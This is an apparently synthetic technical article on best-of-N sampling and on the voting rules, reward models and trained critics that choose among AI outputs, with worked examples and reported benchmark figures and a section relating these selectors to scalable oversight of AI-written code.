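# Trained critics that choose among several AI outputs, and what they offer to scalable oversight

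## Why choosing among sampled outputs is a problem of its own

Best-of-N sampling can improve an AI model's results without retraining the model. The model attempts the same task N times, and some procedure selects one attempt. This can help because the attempts differ. For example, eight tries at a hard programming task might yield two correct programs and six broken ones, and a person or an automated system then has to work out which two are correct.

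The model that produces the attempts is the generator, each attempt is a candidate, and whatever chooses among them is the selector. A selector can be as simple as a vote or a set of tests, or it can be a critic, a second AI model that evaluates outputs. Some critics are ordinary models instructed to evaluate (prompted critics), while others are trained for the job (trained critics).

### Why the same model succeeds once and fails the next time

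A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one different draw near the start can change the rest of the text.

Runs differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests slightly shift the probabilities. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the consequences for coding agents, which work in a loop of reading files, running commands and editing code. The study collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues scored by hidden tests. A trajectory is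 the full record of one attempt, including messages, tool calls, results and final output. Runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

In one of their cases, a small difference in wording led one run to fail and another to succeed. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, both at temperature 0, began a change to the web framework Django with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run decided to "search for" the relevant class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run then searched a single file, and eventually put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

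Other recent tests show the same thing at the level of whole tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web development tasks flipped between pass and fail across two temperature-0 runs of one coding model. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Some newer models look steadier. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran its evaluation three times and found a standard deviation of only 0.004 in Claude Fable 5's grade, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But those grades are averages over 32 applications, and an average can stay stable even when individual tasks switch between success and failure.

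### Measuring what a selector recovers

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a single sample solves. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of tasks that at least one of N samples solves. For one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, pass@1 was 34.4% and coverage with five attempts was 52.9%. All five attempts succeeded on only 15.5% of tasks, so on another 37.4% the agent's success depended on which attempt was chosen.

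If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^N. A task that the generator solves one time in five has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight tries. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that applying this formula to a benchmark's average success rate overestimates the share of tasks solved at least once, because tasks differ in difficulty. For a generator that averages 40%, the formula gives 98% with eight samples. A real generator's share is lower because it solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

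Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks. A single sample solves 40 of them. Eight samples contain a right answer on 70. A selector reads the eight candidates for each task, without an answer key, and ends up with the right one on 58. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, define oracle-gap recovery as the part of the possible gain that the selector obtains:

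recovery = (selector's score − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1)

Here the recovery is (58 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 60%. The "oracle" is a hypothetical selector that always picks a right candidate if there is one, so no real selector can score above coverage. Picking at random would score 40 on average, a recovery of zero. A selector that picks wrong answers more often than chance would score below 40, and its recovery would be negative.

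The system in the example still fails on 42 tasks. On 30 of them, none of the eight candidates is right. On the other 12, at least one candidate is right but the selector chose a wrong one. A better selector could fix at most those 12. The other 30 need more samples or a better generator, and more samples won't fix all of them if the generator has no chance of producing a right answer on some tasks. The balance between the two kinds of failure varies a lot in practice. In the main experiment of Sunkaraneni and colleagues, a selector raised a small model's score from 67.0% to 76.4%, against a coverage of 79.0%, and 89% of the remaining failures had no correct candidate.

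Recovery is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. Recovering 60% of a 30-point gap adds 18 points, while recovering 60% of a 2-point gap adds only 1.2, which hardly justifies the computation. Researchers also use different baselines. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures the gain over a majority vote instead of over pass@1. If a vote would have solved 50 of the 100 invented tasks, the same selector's recovery on that measure is (58 − 50)/(70 − 50), or 40%.

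Sampling more outputs doesn't always reveal which ones are right, as a simple counterexample from Sunkaraneni and colleagues shows. Suppose a task has M possible actions, exactly one of them bad, and the generator proposes all M equally often whichever one is bad. Almost every sample is fine, but no number of samples can show which action is bad. The selector needs information from somewhere else, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer who knows something about the task.

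### Majority voting, and where it stops working

Sometimes, though, the samples do carry a signal, which majority voting uses by extracting the final answer from each candidate and returning the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. With 40 samples per question, voting raised one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, without extra training or a second model.

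The correct answer can win a vote among samples with less than half of the votes. If three of eight samples give the correct answer, 42, and the others give 17, 36, 40, 41 and 54, then 42 wins although most of the samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes more generally that voting can still select the correct answer when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are scattered.

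Voting lowers the chance of a right answer when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time but gives a particular wrong answer more often, its chance of being right under a vote falls towards zero. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with taking a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly for both models, because voting gained more on the questions where it helped than it lost on the others. The test was probably a harsh one for voting, because multiple-choice questions have few possible wrong answers, which makes samples more likely to repeat the same one.

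Drawing more samples does not solve this problem. Voting picks the model's most common answer, so its accuracy levels off at the share of problems where that answer is correct, as Bay and Yearick point out, while coverage keeps rising. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) had already found this gap. On competition-style mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised a small model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but raised the best result from voting or reward models only from 40.50% to 41.41%. That model is old, but *ScaleDiag* (2026) found the same pattern when models had to locate items on a screen. Choosing the most central of eight sampled points changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points, and where extra sampling had produced a correct point, often only one or two of the eight were correct.

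Voting also needs answers that a program can match. Numbers and option letters qualify. Programs, written proofs and reports mostly do not, since two correct ones rarely share their wording. Consider a small coding task: write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Suppose the generator produces three candidates:

- Candidate A sorts the list and returns the element at the middle position, which is wrong for lists of even length.
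- Candidate B sorts the list and, when the length is even, averages the two middle elements. It is correct.
- Candidate C averages the middle elements properly but forgets to sort.

All three texts differ, so each gets one vote. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) describes a workaround for code, which is to run all the programs on the same inputs, group those whose outputs match, and take a program from the largest group. On the input [1, 2, 3, 4], A returns 3 while B and C both return 2.5, so the vote discards A but does not separate B from C. On [4, 1, 3, 2], the three return 3, 2.5 and 2, so there is no largest group. The result depends on which inputs someone chooses to try, and the method does not work for a report or an argument in prose, which cannot be run.

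Chen and colleagues proposed having a language model do the grouping as well. The model reads all the responses together and picks the one most consistent with the rest. This extends voting to free text, but it still selects for agreement, so the most common answer wins even when it is wrong. To do better, a selector has to estimate which candidate is correct.

### What each kind of selector reads and returns

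Some fields have a checker that can determine whether an output is correct, such as a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. In those fields, any gain in coverage directly increases the number of solved tasks. Most work has no such checker, and even a test suite can pass a wrong program. The alternatives are models that evaluate outputs, and they differ mainly in what they take as input and what they produce. The scores and comments below are invented.

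| Selector | What it reads | What it returns | On the median task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The task and one candidate | A number for quality | 0.74 for A, 0.81 for B, 0.69 for C, from three separate readings |
| Critic that writes a critique | The task and a candidate, possibly with test logs | Text that names flaws, often with a verdict | On C: "does not sort the list, so [4, 1, 3, 2] gives 2" |
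| Self-critique | The same material, but the reader is the model that wrote the candidate | The same kind of text or verdict | The model that wrote C reviews C |
| Comparative selection | The task and two or more candidates in one context | A choice | "B" |

A reward model is trained to give one output a numerical score for quality without access to the others, and the selector keeps the candidate with the highest score. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning about a single solution and ends with a yes or a no. Both are forms of pointwise scoring, meaning that they evaluate each candidate in isolation. *GenSelect* proposes a comparative method, in which a model reads all N solutions at once and returns the index of the best.

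A critic is any model that evaluates outputs, whether by a score, a written critique or a choice. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish the ability to tell whether an answer contains a flaw from the ability to describe the flaw in words that a person can check. The first may be enough to pick one candidate out of eight, but the second is more useful to a person who has to decide whether to believe the critic.

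Self-critique, in which the generator does the evaluating, can take any of these forms. The model can score its own output, write comments on it or compare several of its own attempts. The worry is that a model that misunderstood the task while writing will misunderstand it again while reviewing. Critics also differ in how much metadata they see besides the candidate's text, such as test logs, runtime, a validation score or the steps that led to the output. In the median example, a log of what each program returned on [4, 1, 3, 2] would make the choice nearly trivial for a reader who can work out that the right answer is 2.5.

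### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker models, can supervise AI work that they could not evaluate well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two standard definitions. The older one, from 2016, concerns how to use limited human attention well when training AI. The other, from 2022, focuses on the supervisors' limited ability, since the systems they oversee may be better than they are at most of the skills the task requires.

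Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human review well before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow. Best-of-N sampling multiplies that volume. With eight candidates per task, a person who wanted to check everything would have eight times as much to read. The method is meant to avoid that work by having a selector judge the candidates instead. A person may still review the winner, but the other seven candidates usually go unread, so if the selector systematically favors outputs with a certain kind of mistake, those are the outputs the reviewer will see.

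Researchers disagree about how to build this stand-in. Some would judge each output alone, which is simple, runs in parallel and gives every candidate its own score. Others, including Toshniwal and colleagues, would have a model read the candidates together, because they think language models are better at comparing than at grading. A third group would rely less on either kind of judgement and more on evidence. They would run the code, collect the logs and have the critic work from the results.

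Those who are hopeful about using critics for oversight think critics extend human judgement, because confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out takes less skill than finding it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug in code, which is easier to verify than to discover. Sceptics think critics only move the problem, since somebody now has to know whether the critic is right. They can also draw on Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that where human judgement is systematically flawed, optimising work for human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. That paper is about AI-run safety research in general, but searching many candidates for the one that looks best to a critic may have the same effect.

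## The case for judging one output at a time

Judging each candidate separately takes one reading per candidate, while comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons for eight candidates and 3,160 for eighty. A model could instead read all the candidates at once, but the trajectories of coding agents are long. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 38,000 tokens for the work on a single request in real use, so eight attempts would total about 300,000 tokens.

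Scoring each output separately also lets a system reject every candidate. A comparison of eight broken programs still produces a winner, but a score that estimates the chance that a program is correct can be low for all eight. The system can then draw more samples or hand the task to a person. And if scores mean the same thing on different tasks, a reviewer with one hour can start with the lowest-scoring outputs from a day's work.

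Sampling can also stop early. The generator makes one attempt, the judge scores it, and the generator tries again only if the score is below a threshold. If each attempt passes with probability a, independently of the others, the average number of attempts with a limit of N is (1 − (1 − a)^N)/a. For a = 0.5 and N = 8, that is just under two attempts instead of eight.

Rejecting outputs, stopping early and comparing across tasks all require a given score, such as 0.8, to mean about the same thing on every task. Choosing among eight candidates for the same task only requires a correct one to score higher than the wrong ones. A judge can be good at ranking candidates within a task but bad at scoring consistently across tasks, or the reverse.

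### Training on outcomes and on steps

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set out the basic method for training such a judge in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, the generator, on GSM8K, a new set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system kept the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger, but accuracy began to fall when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions.

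Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to give a probability of success after every token instead of once at the end. It learned more slowly but ended up more accurate, perhaps because the extra predictions trained it to follow the reasoning instead of memorizing answers. Even a small verifier helped a large generator. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues and did not check the work thoroughly.

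Researchers call a judge trained on final results an outcome reward model. Some of its training labels are wrong, because a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, through faulty reasoning, counts as correct. A process reward model learns from a label on each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two methods on competition mathematics, using a large process reward model to supply the labels, and had each judge pick one solution out of 500. The judges trained on steps did better at every amount of training data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage at about 8% and notes that checking the steps by hand took a lot of labor. The advantage may be smaller elsewhere, because that set of problems arguably exaggerates the harm from lucky answers.

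Newer methods label steps without people. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, Math-Shepherd, which cuts a solution off after some step and has a model finish it several times. The label for that step is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake.

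*Smaller Models, Smarter Rewards* (Groeneveld, Qin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to short Python programs and describes a weakness of pointwise judges. A small model wrote 36 programs per problem. If four are correct and 32 are wrong, a judge that calls all of them wrong is right 89% of the time. It can learn to do this without reading the programs, in effect by learning to tell from the problem statement how hard the problem is.

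To test for this, they balanced the data so that each problem had as many correct programs as incorrect ones. The accuracy of a small judge trained on the raw data then fell from 66.0% to 51.9%, close to guessing. The accuracy of a larger judge trained on balanced data fell from 73.8% to 65.8%, so it had learned something about the programs themselves. Using these judges to pick the best of three programs raised the success rate from 45% to between 50% and 55%, compared with 65% for a perfect selector.

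### Judges that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model produces its score in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning first. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained generative reward models, which write out a check of the solution before answering yes or no. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Averaging the scores from 32 checks reduces the effect of a mistake in any one.

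In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and buys streaming services instead. Netflix costs him $10. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, and he gets 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution applies the discount to a single $10 price, which gives $8 for the two services and a saving of $42. They actually cost $16 together, so he saves $34. An ordinary reward model scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning judge recomputed the price of the bundle and scored it 0.0015.

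Zhang and colleagues trained their judge on checks written by another model, keeping only those that reached the right verdict. That filter is weak because a random yes-or-no guess is right half the time. They therefore also gave that model a solution with the correct answer, which made errors easier to find, and left the solution out when they trained the judge. On GSM8K, using the judge to select solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

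Nebius, a cloud company, tried the same change on coding agents. Its *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* had first proposed critics that could work alongside frontier models instead of replacing them. Those were regression critics, which read a trajectory and output a number in one pass. Its later *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* compares them with critics that reason before judging a trajectory good or bad. An existing reasoning model that was only prompted to do this accepted too many failures, because most trajectories look plausible.

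Nebius then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers. The first attempt produced a critic that always answered "bad", because most of the training trajectories were failures. Balancing the data fixed that, but the critic still accepted too many failures, so Nebius penalized wrong acceptances more than wrong rejections. In the strictest version, the reward was 1 for rejecting a failure, 0.5 for accepting a success, 0 for rejecting a success and −1 for accepting a failure. If p is the chance that the trajectory succeeded, the average reward is 0.5p − (1 − p) for accepting and 1 − p for rejecting, so accepting gives the higher average reward only when p is above 0.8. When both correct verdicts earn 1 and both wrong ones earn 0, that threshold is 0.5.

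Because each verdict is a yes or a no, Nebius ran the critic ten times per trajectory and averaged the verdicts. With ten attempts at each of 50 SWE-bench tasks, the best critic trained to avoid false acceptance picked more successful attempts than the regression critic. Fifty tasks is a small test, but the result held on attempts from two other agent setups. In the harder of these, the critic that was prompted but not trained did no better than random choice.

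The remaining errors were hard to attribute to the critic. In one case, the agent changed a function's arguments and tested the change successfully, but never found a wrapper function in another file that needed the same change. The wrapper did not appear in the trajectory, so the critic had no way to detect the omission.

### The OpenHands critics

The developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, have released two generations of trained critic. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes the first. The developers ran the agent several times on each task, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet at temperature 1.0, and the critic picked one of the solutions.

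Running the unit tests at the end of a trajectory gives a single result, 1 for success or 0 for failure, for what may be dozens of actions. The critic's training spread this result backward by temporal-difference learning, which sets the value of each step from the value of the next:

r_t = γ · r_{t+1}, with γ = 0.99

In a successful trajectory the last action has the value 1, the one before it 0.99, and an action fifty steps earlier about 0.61. Every action in a failed trajectory has the value 0. Over many trajectories a critic can learn from these labels which kinds of action tend to lead to success, although the labels do not identify the action that caused a failure. The critic was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with an added layer that outputs a number. It raised the share of solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. Wang found it more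 effective than prompting an existing model to rank the attempts, and expected that with enough data such a critic could generalize to software work beyond the benchmark.

The second critic, from 2026, came from a test of that expectation. Wang and colleagues collected 38,241 conversations between users and the agent and divided them into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished. Such work has no hidden tests, so they looked for two signs of success in the projects themselves. The first was whether the project merged the pull request (the proposed set of changes) that the segment belonged to. The second was code survival, the share of a segment's added or modified lines that remain in the final merged version. Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival label.

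To learn from the rest, they had OpenAI's model o3 mark every segment on 24 rubric features, without showing it the outcomes:

- Thirteen features describe problems with the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, repeating a failed action or adding features that nobody asked for.
- Nine describe the user's next message, including its overall tone and whether it contains a correction, a complaint or a request to undo the work.
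- Two record infrastructure faults, either external or caused by the agent.

A model with 4 billion parameters then learned to predict the rubric marks for all segments and the outcomes of the few segments that had them. The best-performing version counted a segment as a success only if all its code survived. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

Wang and colleagues report how well each critic separates success from failure as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful segment scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Critics trained only on benchmark data scored 0.48 at predicting merges and 0.45 at predicting code survival, slightly worse than guessing. The critic trained on code survival and rubrics reached 0.69.

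The two segments compared in an AUC usually come from different tasks, so AUC is a limited measure of how well a judge selects among attempts at the same task. For example, a judge could score every attempt at an easy task 0.9 and every attempt at a hard task 0.1. If nine in ten attempts succeed on the easy task and one in ten on the hard task, the judge's AUC would be 0.90, but its scores wouldn't help choose among attempts at either task. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested selection directly, on 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and some failed. Half of the attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and half from Claude Opus 4.5.

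| What the critic learned from | AUC on real outcomes | Success when choosing the best of 8 | Early stopping: gain over random, in points | Early stopping: average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | 0.45 | 45.6% | 12.9 | 5.12 |
| Pull request merges and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% | 18.4 | 1.44 |
| Code survival only | 0.65 | 63.6% | 19.1 | 1.76 |
| Code survival and rubrics | 0.69 | 73.8% | 17.7 | 1.35 |
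| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0 | 8 |

Each row gives the critic's AUC on the outcome it was trained to predict, except that the benchmark-only critic's AUC is for code survival. On SWE-bench itself, the benchmark-only critic had a respectable-looking AUC of 0.59, but its choices were 12 points worse than random ones.

Each of the 148 tasks has at least one successful attempt, so coverage is 100% and the best critic's recovery is (73.8 − 57.9)/(100 − 57.9), or 38%. The gain is much smaller over all 500 tasks, from 73.2% to 77.8%, because on most tasks the eight attempts all succeed or all fail. Choosing among four attempts from a single model gained even less, 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Part of the larger gain with attempts from different models may therefore come from recognizing which model's attempt to prefer.

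The early-stopping gains are harder to interpret. A critic that chose worse than chance among eight attempts still gained 12.9 points from early stopping, so the procedure or the baseline probably accounts for some of the improvement. Stopping after few attempts doesn't prove good judgement either, since a critic that accepted everything would stop after one. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (OpenHands, 2026) nevertheless presents early stopping as a practical use of the critic, and OpenHands' command-line tool can accept the first attempt whose score passes a threshold the user sets.

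The rubric marks suggest why benchmark training transferred so badly. On SWE-bench, attempts marked as incomplete succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others. In real use, segments with the same mark did about as well as the rest, perhaps because people finished the work themselves and kept the agent's lines. A user's request to remove or revert the work was a much better warning. Segments with such a request had a success rate 13 points lower, but benchmarks have no user to make one. Benchmark labels also have faults. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue.

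Code survival is an imperfect target too. Bugs that no reviewer notices survive, so the critic partly learns what people accept.

### When a model reviews its own work

Self-critique needs no second model, but a model's errors in reviewing may not be independent of its errors in answering. Suppose a generator gets 30% of answers wrong and a reviewer misses 30% of wrong answers. If the errors are unrelated, 9% of all answers are wrong and pass review. If they come from the same misunderstanding, the figure can be as high as 30%. A second reading may well catch a simple slip, such as candidate C's missing sort in the median example. But if the generator had understood the task to guarantee a sorted list, a reviewer with the same understanding would approve the program.

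Early systems such as Reflexion and Self-Refine had shown that a model could criticize its answers and improve them. Huang and colleagues then found in 2023 that without outside feedback, such loops can make answers worse. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, who recount this history, give a simple model that helps to explain it. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, c the chance that a revision keeps a right answer right, and w the chance that it corrects a wrong one. After one revision, the chance of a right answer is

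p · c + (1 − p) · w

In their example of a weak critic, c is 0.7 and w is 0.15. This critic raises a generator's success rate from 10% to 20.5%. But it would lower a success rate of 80% to 59%, because there are more right answers that it can turn wrong. If c and w stay fixed over many rounds, the success rate approaches w/(1 − c + w), which is one third in this example, whatever the starting rate.

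Their measurements fit this pattern. After five rounds of self-critique, Qwen2.5-Coder's score rose from 7.88% to 9.21% on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, its score fell from 77.83% to 76.03%.

### Training a critic by whether its advice works

Xie and colleagues' own method, CTRL, trains a separate critic while the generator stays fixed. The critic first learns to imitate critiques that a model wrote with access to test results, and then trains by reinforcement learning. For a given program, the critic writes several critiques, the generator revises the program once from each, and unit tests grade the revisions. Training raises or lowers the likelihood of each critique depending on whether its revision did better or worse than the group's average. Nobody has to grade the critiques directly, and the critic doesn't see test results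 when in use.

| Feedback given to the generator on CodeContests | Solved | Wrong programs corrected | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Test results alone | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Self-critique written from test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| CTRL critique | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL critique, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

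Plain self-critique broke nearly as many programs as it corrected. Raw test results were not much better, because an error message shows that something is wrong without explaining how to fix it. CTRL did as well as self-critique with access to test results, although its own critic saw none. That critic started from the same Qwen model as the generator, so the improvement came from training it for the job rather than from using a different or stronger model. CTRL's revisions also changed more of the code, with an average similarity between old and new programs of 0.313, compared with 0.482 for self-critique.

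The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of the CodeContests problems unaided, 20.97% with its own critique and 23.03% with CTRL's. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o scored lower with CTRL's critiques (33.39%) than with critiques from the untrained Qwen model (35.36%).

These figures concern critiques used to revise programs, which is a different task from choosing among them. A selector leaves the candidates unchanged, so it can't spoil a correct program, but it can succeed only if one of them is already correct, while a revision may produce a solution that none of the samples contained. CTRL's two stages of training mainly improved different skills. Imitation made the critic better at telling passing programs from failing ones, raising its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 61.2 to 68.6,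 but left the success rate after revision at 8.36%. Reinforcement learning then raised that rate to 11.76% and the F1 score only to 69.1.

Self-critique looks more useful when it is used to choose among outputs. Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning-II*, trained models on 2.5 million programming solutions with critiques. Each model then wrote ten solutions to a new problem and judged each one right or wrong. Choosing by these judgements raised their largest model's score on Python problems from 61.3% to 67.4%. At least one of the ten solutions was correct on 75.6% of the problems, so the model achieved 43% of the possible gain. In C++ it achieved only 6%, rising from 59.8% to 60.6%. Models without this training also improved, including Qwen3-32B, which went from 63.6% to 67.4% in Python. None of the nine models tested got worse in either language.

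The judgements behind these gains were still unreliable. The largest model judged all ten of its own solutions correctly on 47% of the Python problems (92.5% of the easy ones and 17.1% of the hard ones). When it approved several solutions to the same problem, as it often did, Ahmad and colleagues chose the one with the shortest critique, because earlier work had linked long reasoning to wrong answers.

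### When close candidates get the same score

Ties are the main objection to judging candidates one at a time. Scores bunch together, and a judge that gives two programs 5 out of 5 cannot choose between them even if only one works. Ahmad and colleagues had first tried a scale from 1 to 5, but the models mostly used its two ends. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that an ordinary judge gave both trajectories the same score in 26.7% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

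Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues' remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one program a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 3. The usual method gives both programs a 4, while the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.8.

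This eliminated ties, but it improved choices by less than that might suggest. In one of their cases, two agents had each rewritten a slow database query. The agent that succeeded was the only one that had checked its new query against the original on the real database. In 100 evaluations on a scale from 1 to 5, the ordinary judge preferred the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have made it right about 56 times. Averaging over the same scale picked the successful attempt 69 times, and using a scale with 20 levels raised that to 77.

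Across the whole benchmark, the method chose among five attempts per task by GPT-5.5 and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. However, the judge sees two trajectories at a time and scores each one. The results therefore support using graded scores, but don't test them when the judge reads each candidate alone.

Another way to get finer scores is to average repeated verdicts from a reasoning judge, as Nebius did. Ten verdicts give eleven possible scores, and Nebius found that selection kept improving up to about 20 runs per trajectory. But averaging only removes random variation, so if every run overlooks the same missing wrapper function, the average will be wrong even though the verdicts agree.

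*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes using agents to check a claim of success instead of giving it a single score. The agents break the claim into checkable parts, run the checks and record the evidence so that others can replay it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system can decline to give a verdict.

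## The case for reading the outputs side by side

A judge that misses a flaw every time it reads one candidate alone may notice it when comparing that candidate with a second. In the median example, a judge that reads only candidate C has to notice that the sort is missing. If it also reads candidate B, it can see that one program sorts its input and the other does not, and it only has to work out which is right.

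*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) uses contradictions between candidates to look for mistakes. Earlier research had found that language models often miss a mistake in reasoning but can recognize it once told where it is. Where two candidates contradict each other is a good place to look, because at least one of them must be wrong there.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked them one at a time, up to 50 times each. When the three best-scoring solutions were within 5% of one another and gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs, looking for the points where the two solutions diverged and deciding which was right. Comparison raised the number of solved problems from 457 to 467 out of 500 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 125 to 135 out of 200 on another mathematics test. Without it, the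 method did slightly worse on MATH than a majority vote, which solved 460. Comparison helped most where the separate scores were too generous. On MATH, the top three solutions had an average score of nearly 90%.

Reading outputs side by side only works if models are good at comparing, and in 2024 many were not. Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of one right and one wrong solution that had given their own system trouble, and asked other models which was right. GPT-4o chose correctly 43.2% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.1%, where guessing gives 50%. But o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 84.5%. Most of the evidence for comparison comes from reasoning models like it.

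*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what goes wrong with separate scores. For one programming problem, four of 16 candidate programs were correct. A judge reading the programs one at a time gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10, and chose one that was too slow for large inputs. The same model, reading them in pairs, chose a correct program with a faster algorithm. For another problem, only one of the 16 programs was correct. The judge gave it 8 and a wrong program 10 when scoring them separately, but ranked the correct program first when comparing them in pairs.

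The average results agree with these examples. When the model GPT-OSS-20B chose among 16 of its own programs, switching from separate to pairwise scoring raised its success rate on CodeContests from 66.1% to 73.3%. On 300 real software issues, with eight proposed patches for each, taking the first patch solved 26.3%, scoring patches separately solved 28.3%, and comparing them in pairs solved 33.3%. Pairwise judging can use more calls to the model, but it also did better when both methods used the same number. With 64 calls in total for writing and judging, a smaller model averaged about 45% on programming problems with pairwise judging and about 33% with separate scores.

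If all the candidates misread the task in the same way, reading them side by side won't reveal the mistake, because they won't differ on that point.

### How GenSelect works

Comparing candidates in pairs takes many calls. GenSelect puts up to 16 solutions in a single prompt instead. It first appeared in Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, which describes the winning entry in a mathematics competition for AI models, although the competition's time limits kept GenSelect out of the entry itself. The procedure has four steps:

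1. The generator writes N solutions, and a model condenses each into a summary.
2. A prompt presents the problem and the numbered summaries. It instructs the selector to group the solutions by final answer, explain the contradictions between the groups, discard solutions with clear errors and compare the rest.
3. The selector reasons in writing and ends with the number of the best solution.
4. If there are too many candidates for one prompt, the selector works through them in groups, and the winners meet in another round.

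Showing the selector summaries saves space, and Toshniwal and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing it the complete reasoning instead. But a summary has to contain enough to judge. Reasoning models' own summaries sometimes give only the final answer, so Moshkov and colleagues had another model write new ones of up to 2,048 tokens and threw out any that changed the answer. Sixteen summaries of that length take up 32,768 of the 40,960 tokens that the selector QwQ-32B can handle, and its own reasoning has to fit in that total too.

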